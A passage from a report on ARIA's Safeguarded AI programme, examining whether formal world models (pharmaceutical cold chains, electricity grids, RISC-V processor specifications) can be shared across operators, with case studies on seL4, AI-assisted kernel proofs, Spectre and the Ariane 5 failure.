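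Others should be free to use the tooling when it appears. Under Dalrymple's original rules, the tooling teams publish their code under permissive licences and their papers in open access, and they may take out patents only if they promise not to use them against others. Ammann keeps open or permissive licensing as the default, but she has not settled who will maintain the code, its documentation and its standards once ARIA's funding stops. Power stations run for decades, and an operator who relied on a shared model would need a working checker throughout that time.

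## ARIA's application projects: can a domain model serve more than one operator?

While mathematicians were still designing the modelling language, ARIA paid teams in safety-critical fields to find out what the language would have to describe. In August 2024, ARIA's call for proposals offered £5.4m to about ten teams for pilots of 12 to 15 months. Since there were no tools yet, the teams were to draft world models and specifications by hand, or find existing ones. They were also to order their problems by difficulty, so that the teams building the tools could test their work on these problems. ARIA planned for two to four teams to continue with the finished tools, but dropped this second phase when it turned to cybersecurity.

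The pilots are the programme's closest test of whether a domain model can serve several operators, though ARIA did not design them for that purpose. The call lists the signs of progress ARIA would look for: test problems, an understanding of customers' needs, access to data, ways of evaluating controllers, a credible route to deployment and a good fit with the rest of the programme. A team could show all of these with a model that only one company would ever use.

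### Which fields could have a shared model

Dalrymple set seven criteria for application areas. Some are commercial, such as a large potential benefit and a need for trust that currently keeps AI out. Another is that there must be an existing controller to compare against, which also provides the baseline needed for a counterfactual definition of harm. Two of the criteria are directly relevant to sharing a domain model.

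A field has to be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulties should not come from a lack of scientific consensus about how the system works or from trouble in measuring it. Dalrymple wants problems that are hard because they have many interacting parts or, less preferably, because they take too long to compute. Electricity grids fit well because current obeys the same circuit laws in every country, and an engineer who doubts a line's rating can test it. Without scientific consensus, two operators who consulted different experts would end up with different models of the dynamics, and neither would have much reason to accept a certificate based on the other's model.

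It also has to be "predictable in principle", meaning that sensitivity to initial conditions does not make the forecast useless. Suppose an error of 0.1°C in the measured starting state doubles every two days. After ten days it is 32 times as large, or about 3°C. Two operators could agree on the equations and still be unable to prove anything useful about the second week, because any bound they prove has to cover every starting state consistent with their measurements.

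ARIA's list of candidate fields includes some that fit these criteria poorly. Weather prediction is a standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions, and research planning has little settled science to draw on about how long a discovery takes. The call says suitable areas are likely to meet all seven criteria, so ARIA may have meant the list mainly to attract proposals.

Even a field that passes easily needs a lot of local work. One grid problem in the call is keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels. Although the circuit laws stay the same, the list of what is connected changes every week, so a certificate based on last year's list may no longer apply.

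### The pharmaceutical supply-chain project

On its programme page, ARIA singles out one of the pilots, Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management (SAILS). HASH, a venture-backed software start-up, leads the project and worked with computer scientists at the University of Oxford. Biopharmaceutical companies are a demanding test case because many of their products spoil outside a narrow temperature range, and a paperwork error can keep a whole batch in quarantine.

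In 2025, the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies, according to the project's public report, HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. It built a library of supply-chain processes and, with Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers, translated them into mathematical models. It also generated synthetic data so that developers could build prototypes without seeing any company's records. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) names some of the processes: introducing a new product, optimising a supply network, deciding how much safety stock to hold, and handling shipments that leave their permitted temperature range.

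In the interviews, HASH found that companies described much the same problems, including manual planning, poor visibility into suppliers and uncertain customs clearance. This gives some reason to expect that they could share a model. But supply chains with the same problems can behave differently. For example, customs may hold one company's shipments for hours and another's for weeks. Much of the interview material is also about attitudes to AI rather than how supply chains behave. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025), an early account drawing on 35 or more interviewees, looks for patterns in how companies conceive, develop and deploy AI.

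Interviewees told HASH that their companies ran most AI projects in isolation, which made it hard to extend a successful pilot beyond the place where it started. This counts against easy reuse, because the companies had trouble moving a tool even between their own departments, where they control the data and vocabulary on both sides.

HASH uses Petri nets for its models, in which tokens move through a network of places. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, explains the choice in a notebook on the programme hosted by Ink & Switch, a software research lab. A token can stand for a batch of vaccine, and the places for a supplier, a vehicle, a warehouse and quarantine. HASH's variety, stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri nets, also attaches data to each token, such as the batch's temperature exposure and remaining shelf life. These quantities can change continuously and randomly while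 the token stays in one place. Vilkinsons cites a mathematical result that such nets are equivalent to general stochastic hybrid systems, which can describe almost any system that combines software with physical processes.

### What another company could take over

The public report describes six use cases in prose, without equations, nets or fitted parameters. It mentions the library of processes but does not reproduce it. HASH does list what each model contains and what data it needs. The table's division of each model into parts that would or would not suit a second company is an inference from those lists.

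| Use case | Could carry over | Each company has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature control in transit | How containers warm, how products degrade | Packaging data, product tolerances, routes |
| Scaling a recipe up to factory size | Heat transfer, mixing | Recipes, vessel dimensions, validated limits |
| Production planning | How steps compete for machines | Step times, downtime, priorities between products |
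| Supplier management | Types of event, such as audits and late deliveries | Suppliers' records, the effect of each remedy |
| Capacity planning over 5–10 years | The balance of demand and capacity | Forecasts, sites, construction times |
| Response to disruptions | How stock moves and runs out | Orders, stock, rules on moving it between markets |

The first two rows have the most to share because they contain physics. An invented example of a vaccine container shows how far this goes. Suppose the vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8°C. In the simplest model, the temperature $T$ inside approaches the outside temperature $T_{\text{out}}$ at a rate set by the insulation:

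$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{T_{\text{out}}-T}{\tau}.$$

The time constant $\tau$ is larger for better insulation. If the container starts at 5°C and the air outside is at 30°C, it reaches 8°C after

$$t=\tau\ln\frac{30-5}{30-8}\approx 0.128\,\tau.$$

One company's containers have a time constant of 40 hours and reach the limit after about 5 hours. Another's have a time constant of 100 hours and reach the limit after nearly 13. An eight-hour wait on an airport apron spoils the first shipment and leaves the second within range. The companies can share the equation, and each has to measure only the time constant of its own containers.

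A third company packs its containers with panels that melt at 5°C. While the panels melt, they absorb the incoming heat and the temperature inside hardly changes. No value of $\tau$ reproduces this, so the company needs a different equation. If the shared model has an open interface around the container, engineers can replace that component and keep the rest. Otherwise they have to rebuild the model. HASH's data list includes the type of container, the coolant and the results of qualification tests, which an engineer would need to choose the right equation.

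Operators can share much less of a model for supplier management. The model has to predict how a supplier's quality will change and how much an audit or a warning would improve it. No law comparable to the warming equation describes this, and companies have little data because they rarely observe their suppliers' operations. By Dalrymple's criteria, this part of the field is hardly known in principle. Grid operators can share much more of a model because physics covers most of what a dispatcher needs to predict, whereas people decide much of what happens in a supply chain. For example, a quality manager releases a batch, or a regulator refuses to let one country's stock go to another. HASH reports that companies often cannot move a product between markets even when the two versions are chemically identical, because the approvals and labels differ.

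HASH's safety criteria also vary in how easily other companies could reuse them. For shipments, the AI system must never deliver a product that has failed or still needs assessment after a temperature breach, a rule most companies could adopt as written. It must also never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach. A company with urgent orders might reject this rule, because the fastest route to a hospital that has run out of vaccine may be slightly riskier. Another rule forbids moving stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one, which can't be applied until someone has ranked the destinations.

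The ranking shows how easily a value judgement gets into the model. For production planning, HASH includes each product's importance to the business and to customers in the formal model, alongside processing times and machine downtime. A second company that adopted this model would also adopt the first company's priorities, unless the modellers had kept them in a separate module. Vilkinsons's post for Ink & Switch separates what a controller should optimise from what must never happen, with "never" certified up to a probability $\varepsilon$. This separation makes $\varepsilon$ easy to change from one company to the next, but it doesn't help with priorities that are mixed in with the dynamics.

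There is no published evidence that a second company has reused a SAILS domain model. HASH describes work with several industrial partners but doesn't identify a model that was built for one partner and then run by another. ARIA's programme page mentions no such case from the other pilots. HASH has made its general tools public, including Petrinaut, its editor and simulator for Petri nets, and SemType, an open registry of data types meant to give people and AI agents a shared vocabulary. Such a registry could help when two companies use one word for different things, provided they adopt its definitions. The tools support the reuse of a language, which is not evidence that anyone can reuse a model of a cold chain.

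Reusing certificates is further off still. In a May 2026 company post, Vilkinsons says HASH is excited about extending its platform to provide probabilistic proofs of safety. The public report puts full automation at the end of a six-step path that begins with bringing a company's data together and writing down how the company makes decisions. HASH expects the early steps to involve only monitoring and prediction for many companies, with a person making every decision.

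### Whether such a model can be accurate enough

A shared model is of no use if an adequate one cannot exist. Andrew Dickson raises this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. Dickson thinks nobody has the rules or measurements needed for a close match in complicated systems, above all living ones. If he is right, developers could prove things about rough approximations but could not get strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in reality.

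The paper on guaranteed-safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues had published a few months earlier already contained replies to this kind of objection. The one that works best for a supply chain is that a model needs only enough detail for its specification. A model used to keep a vaccine safe in transit doesn't have to simulate the vaccine's molecules, because it can use the manufacturer's tests of how long the vaccine survives at various temperatures. Dickson is right that biology is hard to predict from first principles, but the tests make that prediction unnecessary here.

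This reply gets weaker as the products get more complicated. HASH notes that cell and gene therapies are extremely sensitive to time, temperature and handling, and that their failure rates can be high. Some therapies start from a single patient's own cells, so the manufacturer has only one batch and cannot test many copies of it. A shared cold-chain model would probably cover paracetamol and most vaccines long before it covered these therapies.

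Their other main reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. This keeps the proof sound, but the proof may then establish nothing useful. Suppose customs officers at one border may hold a container for up to 72 hours in 30°C heat, and nobody can defend a probability for the length of the delay. Even the better-insulated container passes 8°C after 13 hours. The verifier has to assume the worst delay, so it cannot certify any route across that border unless the container waits in cold storage. That result is useful if another route exists. If every route crosses such a border, every controller fails verification, including the one the company already uses with few losses.

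The operator can avoid this by showing that long delays are rare or do not happen at that border. This requires records of customs delays and some reason to think next year's delays will be similar. Dickson's objection applies here as a practical measurement problem. Different companies may also need different records, so each would have to solve the problem again.

Dalrymple and colleagues' remark that other safety methods leave their assumptions unstated is a good argument for writing assumptions down, since an auditor can do more with a stated 72-hour delay than with an unstated one, but it does not show that a bound of one in ten thousand is true. ARIA's selection criteria exclude fields where the science is unsettled or the measurements cannot be obtained, so ARIA in effect concedes part of Dickson's case. A defender of guaranteed-safe AI can accept that exclusion and still claim that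 the approach works for the grid and the vaccine container. That claim is much harder to extend to suppliers' behaviour, or to an AI system that acts in many fields at once.

### Who owns the models

Under Dalrymple's first thesis, application teams own the models, libraries and control systems they build. He wants the tooling to be open, partly because a patchwork of proprietary rights would make it harder for parties to check each other's certificates.

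The same reasoning applies to the domain models. If a company publishes its certificate but keeps the model secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the model allows for a three-day customs delay or assumes that every container clears in an hour, because the proof would be valid in either case.

Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information. Dalrymple suggests that parties who distrust each other could use such proofs to verify that an AI system meets its specification, though the computation required is substantial but falling. Ammann also mentions them for cases where a company has to protect sensitive information. A company could use one to show that it holds a correct proof about a hidden model, but not that the model describes the world, because someone who knows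 about customs and containers has to read the model to judge that.

ARIA's terms for the pilots allowed application teams to share some information with each other. In the call, ARIA expected some product developers and customer organisations to collaborate, and planned to agree with each team during contract negotiations what information it could comfortably share with the others. Nobody could pass this "specification information" to anyone outside the programme without the source's permission. The data licence ARIA requested covered only non-commercial, pre-competitive research by the tooling teams and the since-cancelled machine-learning part, so it gave other application teams no right to the data.

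Companies would have been reluctant to take part without these limits. HASH found that large firms hesitate even to send data to an outside AI provider, and that suppliers may refuse to share data with their customers. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps the same general division and still allows applications to have proprietary, sensitive or commercial components.

A privately owned model can still be reused. HASH, or a company like it, could sell one cold-chain model to fifty drug manufacturers and improve it with each contract. The customers would share the cost of building it without seeing each other's data. But the supplier would control access to the science. A regulator could examine the model only on the supplier's terms, an independent scientist might not see it at all, and a customer who wanted to leave would have to start again. If the supplier had made a mistake in the warming equation,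 all fifty manufacturers would have it too, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it.

A more promising division would be to publish the general dynamics and keep the fitted parameters private. A manufacturer may well get a commercial advantage from its recipes, routes and suppliers' failure rates, but nobody gets one from the equation for a warming container. ARIA's rules permit this split, since a team may publish anything it owns, but they give teams no incentive to do it. Whoever pays for the first audit of the open part also benefits competitors who paid nothing. A public funder or an industry body could remove that obstacle by paying for the audit itself and requiring open publication in return.

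### Rebuilding with AI instead of sharing

The case for sharing depends on models being hard to build. If an AI system can write a new model in an afternoon for each deployment, operators may prefer one that fits their site to a general one they have to adapt.

A simple calculation shows what would be left of the saving. Let $C$ be the cost of building a domain model and $A$ the cost of having people audit it. Let $L$ be the local work that each operator has to do in any case, such as fitting parameters and writing the specification. An operator who uses a shared model also has to check that it applies to the site, at a cost of $d$. With $n$ operators, separate models cost $n(C+A+L)$ in total, and one shared model costs $C+A+n(L+d)$. Sharing therefore saves

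$$(n-1)(C+A)-nd.$$

In an invented example with five operators, the audit takes 20 person-weeks, the local work takes 30, and checking that the shared model applies takes 8. Building a model takes 60 person-weeks by hand or 2 with AI.

| Total for five operators | Built by hand | Built with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 550 | 260 |
| One shared model | 270 | 212 |
| Saved by sharing | 280 | 48 |

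AI reduces the total work in both rows, but it cuts the saving from about half of the total to less than a fifth. Almost all of the remaining saving comes from the audit, and it depends on $d$ being small. If checking that the shared model applies took 20 weeks, as long as a fresh audit, sharing would take 12 weeks more than building five models. Clear validity conditions keep this check short because an operator can compare a list of stated circumstances with the site instead of studying the whole model.

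SAILS suggests which of these costs matter most in practice. HASH calls access to usable data the most consistent barrier to pilots, and much of the knowledge about how planners make decisions is unwritten. Obtaining the data and recording this knowledge are both part of the local work $L$, which sharing does not reduce. The hundred interviews were partly meant to gather this knowledge. Some of what they revealed about the industry in general may be useful to many companies, but each company still has to explain how its own planners weigh one product against another.

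The cost of building a good world model with AI is less certain than the cost of writing code with it. Ammann cites MirrorCode, a 2026 experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help, a task estimated to take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. That supports a low figure for $C$, though the result was easier to check than a model of a supply chain would be. A copy of an existing program can be compared with the original on any input, whereas a supply chain model can be checked only against past events, which may not include the rare combinations that matter most for safety.

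ARIA originally meant to study this question directly. Dalrymple planned to train AI systems to extract parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, take models from scientific papers and propose new ones from data, with people reviewing every change. That plan ended along with the rest of the machine-learning part. HASH has continued to work on it, and Vilkinsons writes that the company's platform uses AI to build very detailed models quickly. He gives no error rates, and neither he nor the public report compares an AI-drafted supply-chain model with one that experts built by hand.

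Auditing is the work least likely to shrink as quickly. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. HASH's report contains a small example of the kind of error they will need to find. Its criteria for capacity planning are meant to prevent serious shortages and needless investment, but the second requirement, as printed, is that significant investment *is* made in supply that nobody needs. Any reader can see the intended meaning, but a verifier would enforce the requirement as written. An AI drafting assistant might catch such an error, or might faithfully translate it into logic.

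AI could also make auditing cheaper, for instance by finding edge cases and showing reviewers what a specification permits. Ammann's programme is funding such tools. If they work well enough, $A$ will fall along with $C$, and the economic case for sharing will weaken further. But separate models could still share mistakes. If fifty operators asked the same AI system for a cold-chain model, it might leave the same failure out of all fifty, and each operator's small audit team would have to notice the omission on its own.

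An audited shared model could still be useful to operators who build their own. They could treat it as a reference and use a checker to test whether their model allows every behaviour that the reference allows under local conditions. Where it does not, the difference is either a fact about the site or an error, and a person would need to review only that difference. Operators would then reuse the auditors' work without running the shared model. This requires both models to have an exact meaning in a common language and the owner of the reference to let others read it.

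## Processor models and verified software: formal reuse in practice

Computer processors already have public reference models, written in a language with an exact meaning. Each one describes an instruction set, the list of operations a processor makes available to programs. Chip makers build processors that carry out these instructions, and programmers write software that relies on them, usually without knowing which chip will run it.

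For a long time the official descriptions of processors were mostly prose. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) gives the length of one ARM manual as 6,300 pages and one Intel manual as 4,700. Proofs need a formal model, so verification researchers wrote their own. These models usually covered a fragment of one instruction set and worked in one proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in it. Each group had to test its own model, and the other groups didn't benefit from that work. Armstrong and colleagues wanted models that many projects could use and test together.

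### What an instruction-set model contains

A model of this kind describes the processor's registers, its memory and its current privilege level, and specifies how each instruction changes them. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may implement. In its model, a load instruction, which copies data from memory into a register, works as follows:

1. The model decodes the 32-bit instruction into a destination register, a register that contains an address, and an offset.
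2. It adds the offset to the address. If the result is badly aligned for the size of the data, the processor may raise an exception.
3. It translates the program's address into a physical one using the operating system's page tables. If the program has no right to read that page, the processor raises an exception.
4. Otherwise, it reads 1, 2, 4 or 8 bytes and puts them in the destination register.

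In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the RISC-V model is a world model of a computer. It covers chips that behave differently, because the specification leaves some choices to the manufacturer. For example, one chip may complete a misaligned load while another raises an exception, so the model has a setting for this. A proof that assumes only one setting applies only to chips built that way.

Processor specifications are binding on manufacturers, so when a chip's behaviour differs from the specification, the chip is normally at fault. This gives processor models an advantage that grid and supply-chain models cannot have, because when a power line behaves differently from its model, the modeller has to change the model.

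### One source for tests and proofs

Armstrong and colleagues write their models in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. Software turns a single Sail description into definitions for several proof assistants and into an emulator, which runs programs as the described processor would. Engineers can boot an operating system on the emulator to find mistakes, then correct the description, and the next proof starts from the corrected version. If testing and proof used separate models, a correction to one might never reach the other.

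The software that generates these versions can introduce its own errors, and the team judged that proving it correct would take too much work. Instead, they turned one model's version for the proof assistant Isabelle back into an emulator and successfully ran the usual tests on it.

Sail's designers deliberately made it only as expressive as ARM's instruction set required, because each extra feature needs a translation into C and into every supported proof assistant. ARIA, by contrast, wants its language to accommodate almost any model, including ones with infinitely many states. Sail is therefore good evidence that teams within one field can share a language, but much weaker evidence that one language can serve many fields.

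The models varied considerably in size in 2019:

| Instruction set | Origin of the model | Lines of Sail | Operating systems booted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMv8.3-A, public version | Translated from ARM's own definition | 23,000 | None listed |
| ARMv8.3-A, internal version | Translated from ARM's own definition | 30,000 | Linux |
| RISC-V | Written by hand | 5,000 | seL4, Linux |
| MIPS | Written by hand | 2,000 | FreeBSD |
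| CHERI-MIPS, a research design with extra memory protection | Written by hand | 4,000 | FreeBSD |

*The Sail ISA specification language*, a page in the OCaml programming language's package index, now also lists complete Sail specifications for several later ARM versions.

### How the models were tested

ARM has a suite of more than 30,000 test programs, which makers of ARM-compatible processors run before they approve a design. Armstrong and colleagues ran the 15,400 that used only features their Sail translation supported. The translation passed all but 24 of the tests that ARM's original definition passed. When the team tried booting operating systems, the ARM model could run a 2016 version of Linux, but newer versions failed when switching between programs. The team had not fully worked out why.

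Because the emulator is generated from the model, it can also show which parts of the model a test has exercised. Booting FreeBSD executed 84.8% of the lines of code generated from the MIPS model, and a dedicated test suite executed 97.8%. The rest was mostly code for rare instructions and error cases. Auditors of a grid model could use the same kind of measurement to find equations that no historical data has tested.

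Tests on real chips can show that a model forbids behaviour that occurs, but they can't easily show that it allows too much. According to RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, the page for the official Sail model, researchers ran a library of about 7,000 small concurrency tests on a RISC-V board and saw only the simplest behaviour, in which all processor cores agree on one order of events. The specification allows stranger results, and a future chip may produce them, so a proof that covers only this board's behaviour could fail on that chip.

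Another way to test a model is to compare it with one that other people wrote. Before the Sail model, RISC-V engineers mostly relied on a simulator called Spike. *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector* (Schlägl, Ruep and Große, 2026) compares the two on about 162,000 generated test cases for vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. The results differed in 0.23% of the test cases with only valid instructions and in 3.73% of those that included invalid ones. In 1,803 cases, the Sail model executed an instruction that Spike rejected. The researchers suspect that the Sail model lacks some checks for illegal combinations of settings, and they confirmed two other bugs in it by studying the specification and the code.

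A missing check of this sort could make a proof misleading. Someone might prove that a program never executes an illegal instruction, and the program could still crash on a real chip that rejects an instruction the model accepts. Spike has had bugs as well, and Armstrong's team found and fixed some of them while writing the Sail model, so having both models improved each of them.

### Two projects on one model

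The largest published proof on the official RISC-V model covers xv6, a small teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the compiled kernel, so their proof does not assume that the compiler is correct. Among other things, they prove that if a user types `echo hello world` at the console, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors. This holds even if several cores run at once and the power fails at any moment.

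They used the processor model unchanged except for fixing one bug they found. It describes only a single core, so they had to write their own models of the shared memory, disk controller, serial ports, interrupt controller and power failures. Similarly, an operator who adopts a shared grid model would get the physics but still have to model the local equipment.

Their memory model also limits where the theorem applies. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag to show that the message is ready. In their model, the two writes always reach memory in that order, but another core may still see the new flag and read the old message unless its code includes an instruction to keep its reads in order. The official RISC-V rules also allow the writes to take effect in the wrong order unless the writing program includes an instruction to prevent it. The theorem therefore covers only computers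 that always keep writes in order, and a buyer of a RISC-V chip would have to check whether the chip does.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) uses the same processor model for a very different program, a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs. The theorem is that the engine never crashes, whatever JavaScript program a user gives it. Ebner reused the xv6 project's configuration of the Sail model and some of its tools, which gave the new project a large head start. The evidence is preliminary because an AI agent wrote the report and the proofs are not yet public.

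Both proofs use the same processor model, but together they do not give a verified JavaScript engine on a verified kernel. SafeJIT's proof assumes a model of how Linux treats a running program, whereas the verified kernel is xv6. Combining the two results would require adapting the engine to xv6 and proving that xv6 provides everything the engine assumes. The shared processor model makes it possible to write such a proof.

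### Keeping a shared model up to date

RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the instruction set, has adopted the Sail model. The model has grown far beyond its 2019 version and now includes floating-point, vector and cryptographic instructions, boots Linux, FreeBSD and seL4, and produces definitions for the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. According to RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal*, version 0.9 appeared in October 2025 and version 0.10 in February 2026. In April, Mundkur (2026) recorded the changes for the next version in *Prepare release 0.11*.

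The model is still incomplete. At the end of 2025, contributors were only starting to add small pieces of support for debugging and for hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine. The emulator in version 0.10 could not yet simulate several cores. According to RISC-V International's *2025-12-03 TSC Meeting* (2025), the minutes of its technical steering committee, contributors had added 17 extensions that year and cut the queue of proposed changes from 57 to 27. The committee credited part of this progress to a newly hired contractor who worked alongside the volunteers. It had not decided what role Sail should have among the organisation's other tools.

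The committee also wanted a better process for clarifications to the written specification. When RISC-V International clarifies the manual, somebody has to update the Sail model and the official tests, or they will no longer match it. Teams then have to rerun their proofs on the new model and repair any that fail. If this takes paid staff for a specification that people control completely, a shared model of a changing electricity grid will need at least as much maintenance.

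### What users of the seL4 proof take on

A manufacturer who adopts the seL4 microkernel can reuse its finished proof instead of redoing it. A microkernel is a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and leaves most other work, such as managing files, to those programs. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components including seL4 held up under sustained attack by testers. One of the test systems was a manned helicopter.

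A manufacturer that reuses the seL4 proof has to accept its conditions. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes on a single core of one ARM design. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Klein and two colleagues later removed the assumption about the compiler for ARM, and researchers have since extended the proof to other processors. Each version of the proof still covers only particular configurations. If a manufacturer turned on support for a second core, the 2009 proof would not cover the kernel, even though most of the code would be the same.

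Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years on the proof, compared with 2.2 on designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries, and they expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only six person-years. They also published what it cost to update the proof after two changes:

- Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed about 12% of the kernel's prototype and added another 37%. Updating the proof took one and a half to two person-years, or about 32% of the effort spent on verification up to then.
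- Adding a single-use permission for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The second change took far more work for its size because it broke properties that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Operators who share a grid model could face the same problem. Adding a new type of generator might affect only the proofs about generators, whereas a small change to how the model represents time could affect every proof.

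AI agents have since made new proofs much cheaper. The figures below are not directly comparable, because the xv6 and SafeJIT proofs cover compiled machine code and the 2009 seL4 proof did not.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | About 200,000 | 23 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days, with AI agents |
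| SafeJIT (2026) | About 6,500 | About 485,000 | 75 | Four weeks, with AI agents |

Updates may also become less laborious. Kaashoek and Zeldovich recently used AI agents to move their entire proof from Rocq to Lean, a larger rewrite than most model updates would require. However, the agents worked from detailed plans, and the two researchers were heavily involved in designing the specifications. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

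### Spectre and the behaviour that the models omit

In January 2018, researchers including Jann Horn at Google and Paul Kocher disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that affected most fast processors. They exploit the fact that processors guess. When a program has to make a check that takes time, the processor guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess turns out to be wrong, it discards the results and restores its registers. An attack can work like this:

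1. A program checks that an index is within a table before using it. The attacker supplies valid indices many times, so the processor comes to expect the check to succeed.
2. The attacker supplies an index far outside the table. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads a secret byte, say 83. It then uses this value to load entry 83 of a second table.
3. The check fails. The processor discards the results, so the registers and memory contain exactly what the instruction set requires.
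4. Entry 83 is still in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries, finds that entry 83 is the fastest, and so learns the secret.

Someone could have proved beforehand that this program never reads outside its table. The proof would still be correct, because the forbidden read never happens in the instruction-set model. That model doesn't include this kind of cache or how long a load takes, so it cannot express a harm predicate such as "an attacker learns the secret from timings", just as the shared grid model could not express the hospital's voltage dips.

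Proofs about different programs, by different teams and in different proof assistants, all had this omission because they used the same abstraction of a processor. Many researchers knew they were leaving out timing. For example, the seL4 team's 2013 proof that the kernel keeps one program's information from another explicitly excluded timing channels. Anyone who read that condition knew timing attacks were possible, but had no way of knowing that an attacker could steer the processor's predictions to read almost any secret within reach.

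The omission is hard to repair because guessing and caching differ from chip to chip, and manufacturers want to be free to change them. In 2021, Marco Guarnieri and colleagues published a proposal to supplement an instruction set with a contract that states what a chip may leak. Proofs could then rely on the contract, and manufacturers would have to show that their chips satisfy it. The official RISC-V model still leaves out timing. It lists an extension guaranteeing that the time certain instructions take doesn't depend on the data, with a remark that the extension has no impact on the model. In January 2026, RISC-V International was looking for people to lead a group on timing fences, instructions meant to stop one program from affecting the timing of the next.

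### A shared error compared with many separate ones

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of containing a serious omission, and that every site whose model has one fails. If 100 deployments share one model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. If each has its own model, with the same chance of an error and no connection between the errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

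This doesn't mean that sharing is safer, because the expected number of failed sites is one in both cases. Sharing makes it less likely that any site fails, but many more sites fail when it happens. With separate models, there is less than a 10% chance that more than two sites fail, and practically no chance that all 100 do.

Whether a shared model is acceptable depends on how harm grows with the number of sites that fail. When one electricity grid fails, its neighbours can send power and repair crews, but not if they have failed too. Suppose the failure of one grid does 1 unit of harm and the failure of all 100 at once does 1,000. If each model has a 1% chance of a serious omission that causes failure, the expected harm is $0.01\times1{,}000=10$ units with a shared model and about 1 unit with separate models. The shared model's chance of a serious omission would have to fall to 0.1% to match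 the expected harm from separate models.

Sharing makes such an improvement more likely because more people examine the model. An operating-system proof, a JavaScript engine and a systematic comparison with Spike have all provided opportunities to expose mistakes in the RISC-V model, and a single correction can reach all its users. But such scrutiny mostly finds errors in what a model contains. Many years of proofs and tests on instruction-set models did not reveal Spectre, because the models left out the speculative execution and cache timing that the attack exploits.

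Separate models are also less independent than the calculation assumes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers wrote separate programs to the same specification. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Modellers who learn from the same textbooks will probably make some of the same mistakes.

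A field that shares one model can regain some independence by maintaining a second, written by other people, for comparison. If each model independently has a 1% chance of a particular omission, the chance that both have it is 1 in 10,000. The comparison between Sail and Spike shows that this can work, although someone still has to run the tests that reveal a difference. That comparison could not have revealed Spectre, because Spike is also a model of the instruction set and leaves out the same behaviour.

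### Reuse outside the validity conditions: Ariane 5

A model or program can also be correct for its original purpose and fail when somebody reuses it elsewhere. On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. This software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number stayed well below this limit on Ariane 4 flights, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster, and the number became too large.

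The Ariane 4 developers had identified seven variables that could overflow in this way and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because physical limits or a large safety margin appeared to rule out an overflow. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but they did not record it in the program code. The specification for the unit on Ariane 5 did not include the new rocket's trajectory either, so the engineers had nothing to check that reasoning against. The calculation that failed was not needed on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

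The developers' reasoning was a validity condition, but they had not recorded it where later users would find it. An assume-guarantee contract would include it as an assumption about the input. Anyone joining the software to a model of the new rocket would then have to prove that the Ariane 5 trajectory kept the number below 32,767, and the attempt would fail before launch. Ebner describes a similar discovery in SafeJIT. The engine stores pointers in 48 bits, so every address it uses for its data has to be below $2^{47}$. Nothing had guaranteed this in all cases, and the gap was discovered because the proof could not be completed without that guarantee.

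A proof exposes an assumption like this only if the model includes the relevant quantity. If the model has no cache, for example, the proof can be completed without anyone stating that cache timing is harmless. Some assumptions also can't be settled in advance. An operator can promise that a power line's rating is correct today, but not that no storm will damage the line next month, so such conditions have to be checked while the system is running.

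Ariane 5 did have a run-time check. The processor in its inertial reference unit detected the failed conversion, and the unit shut itself down as designed. The designers had assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which a backup unit could cover. But the backup ran the same software on the same data and had failed 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The inquiry board concluded that the designers should have treated software as faulty until the best available methods had shown it to be correct.

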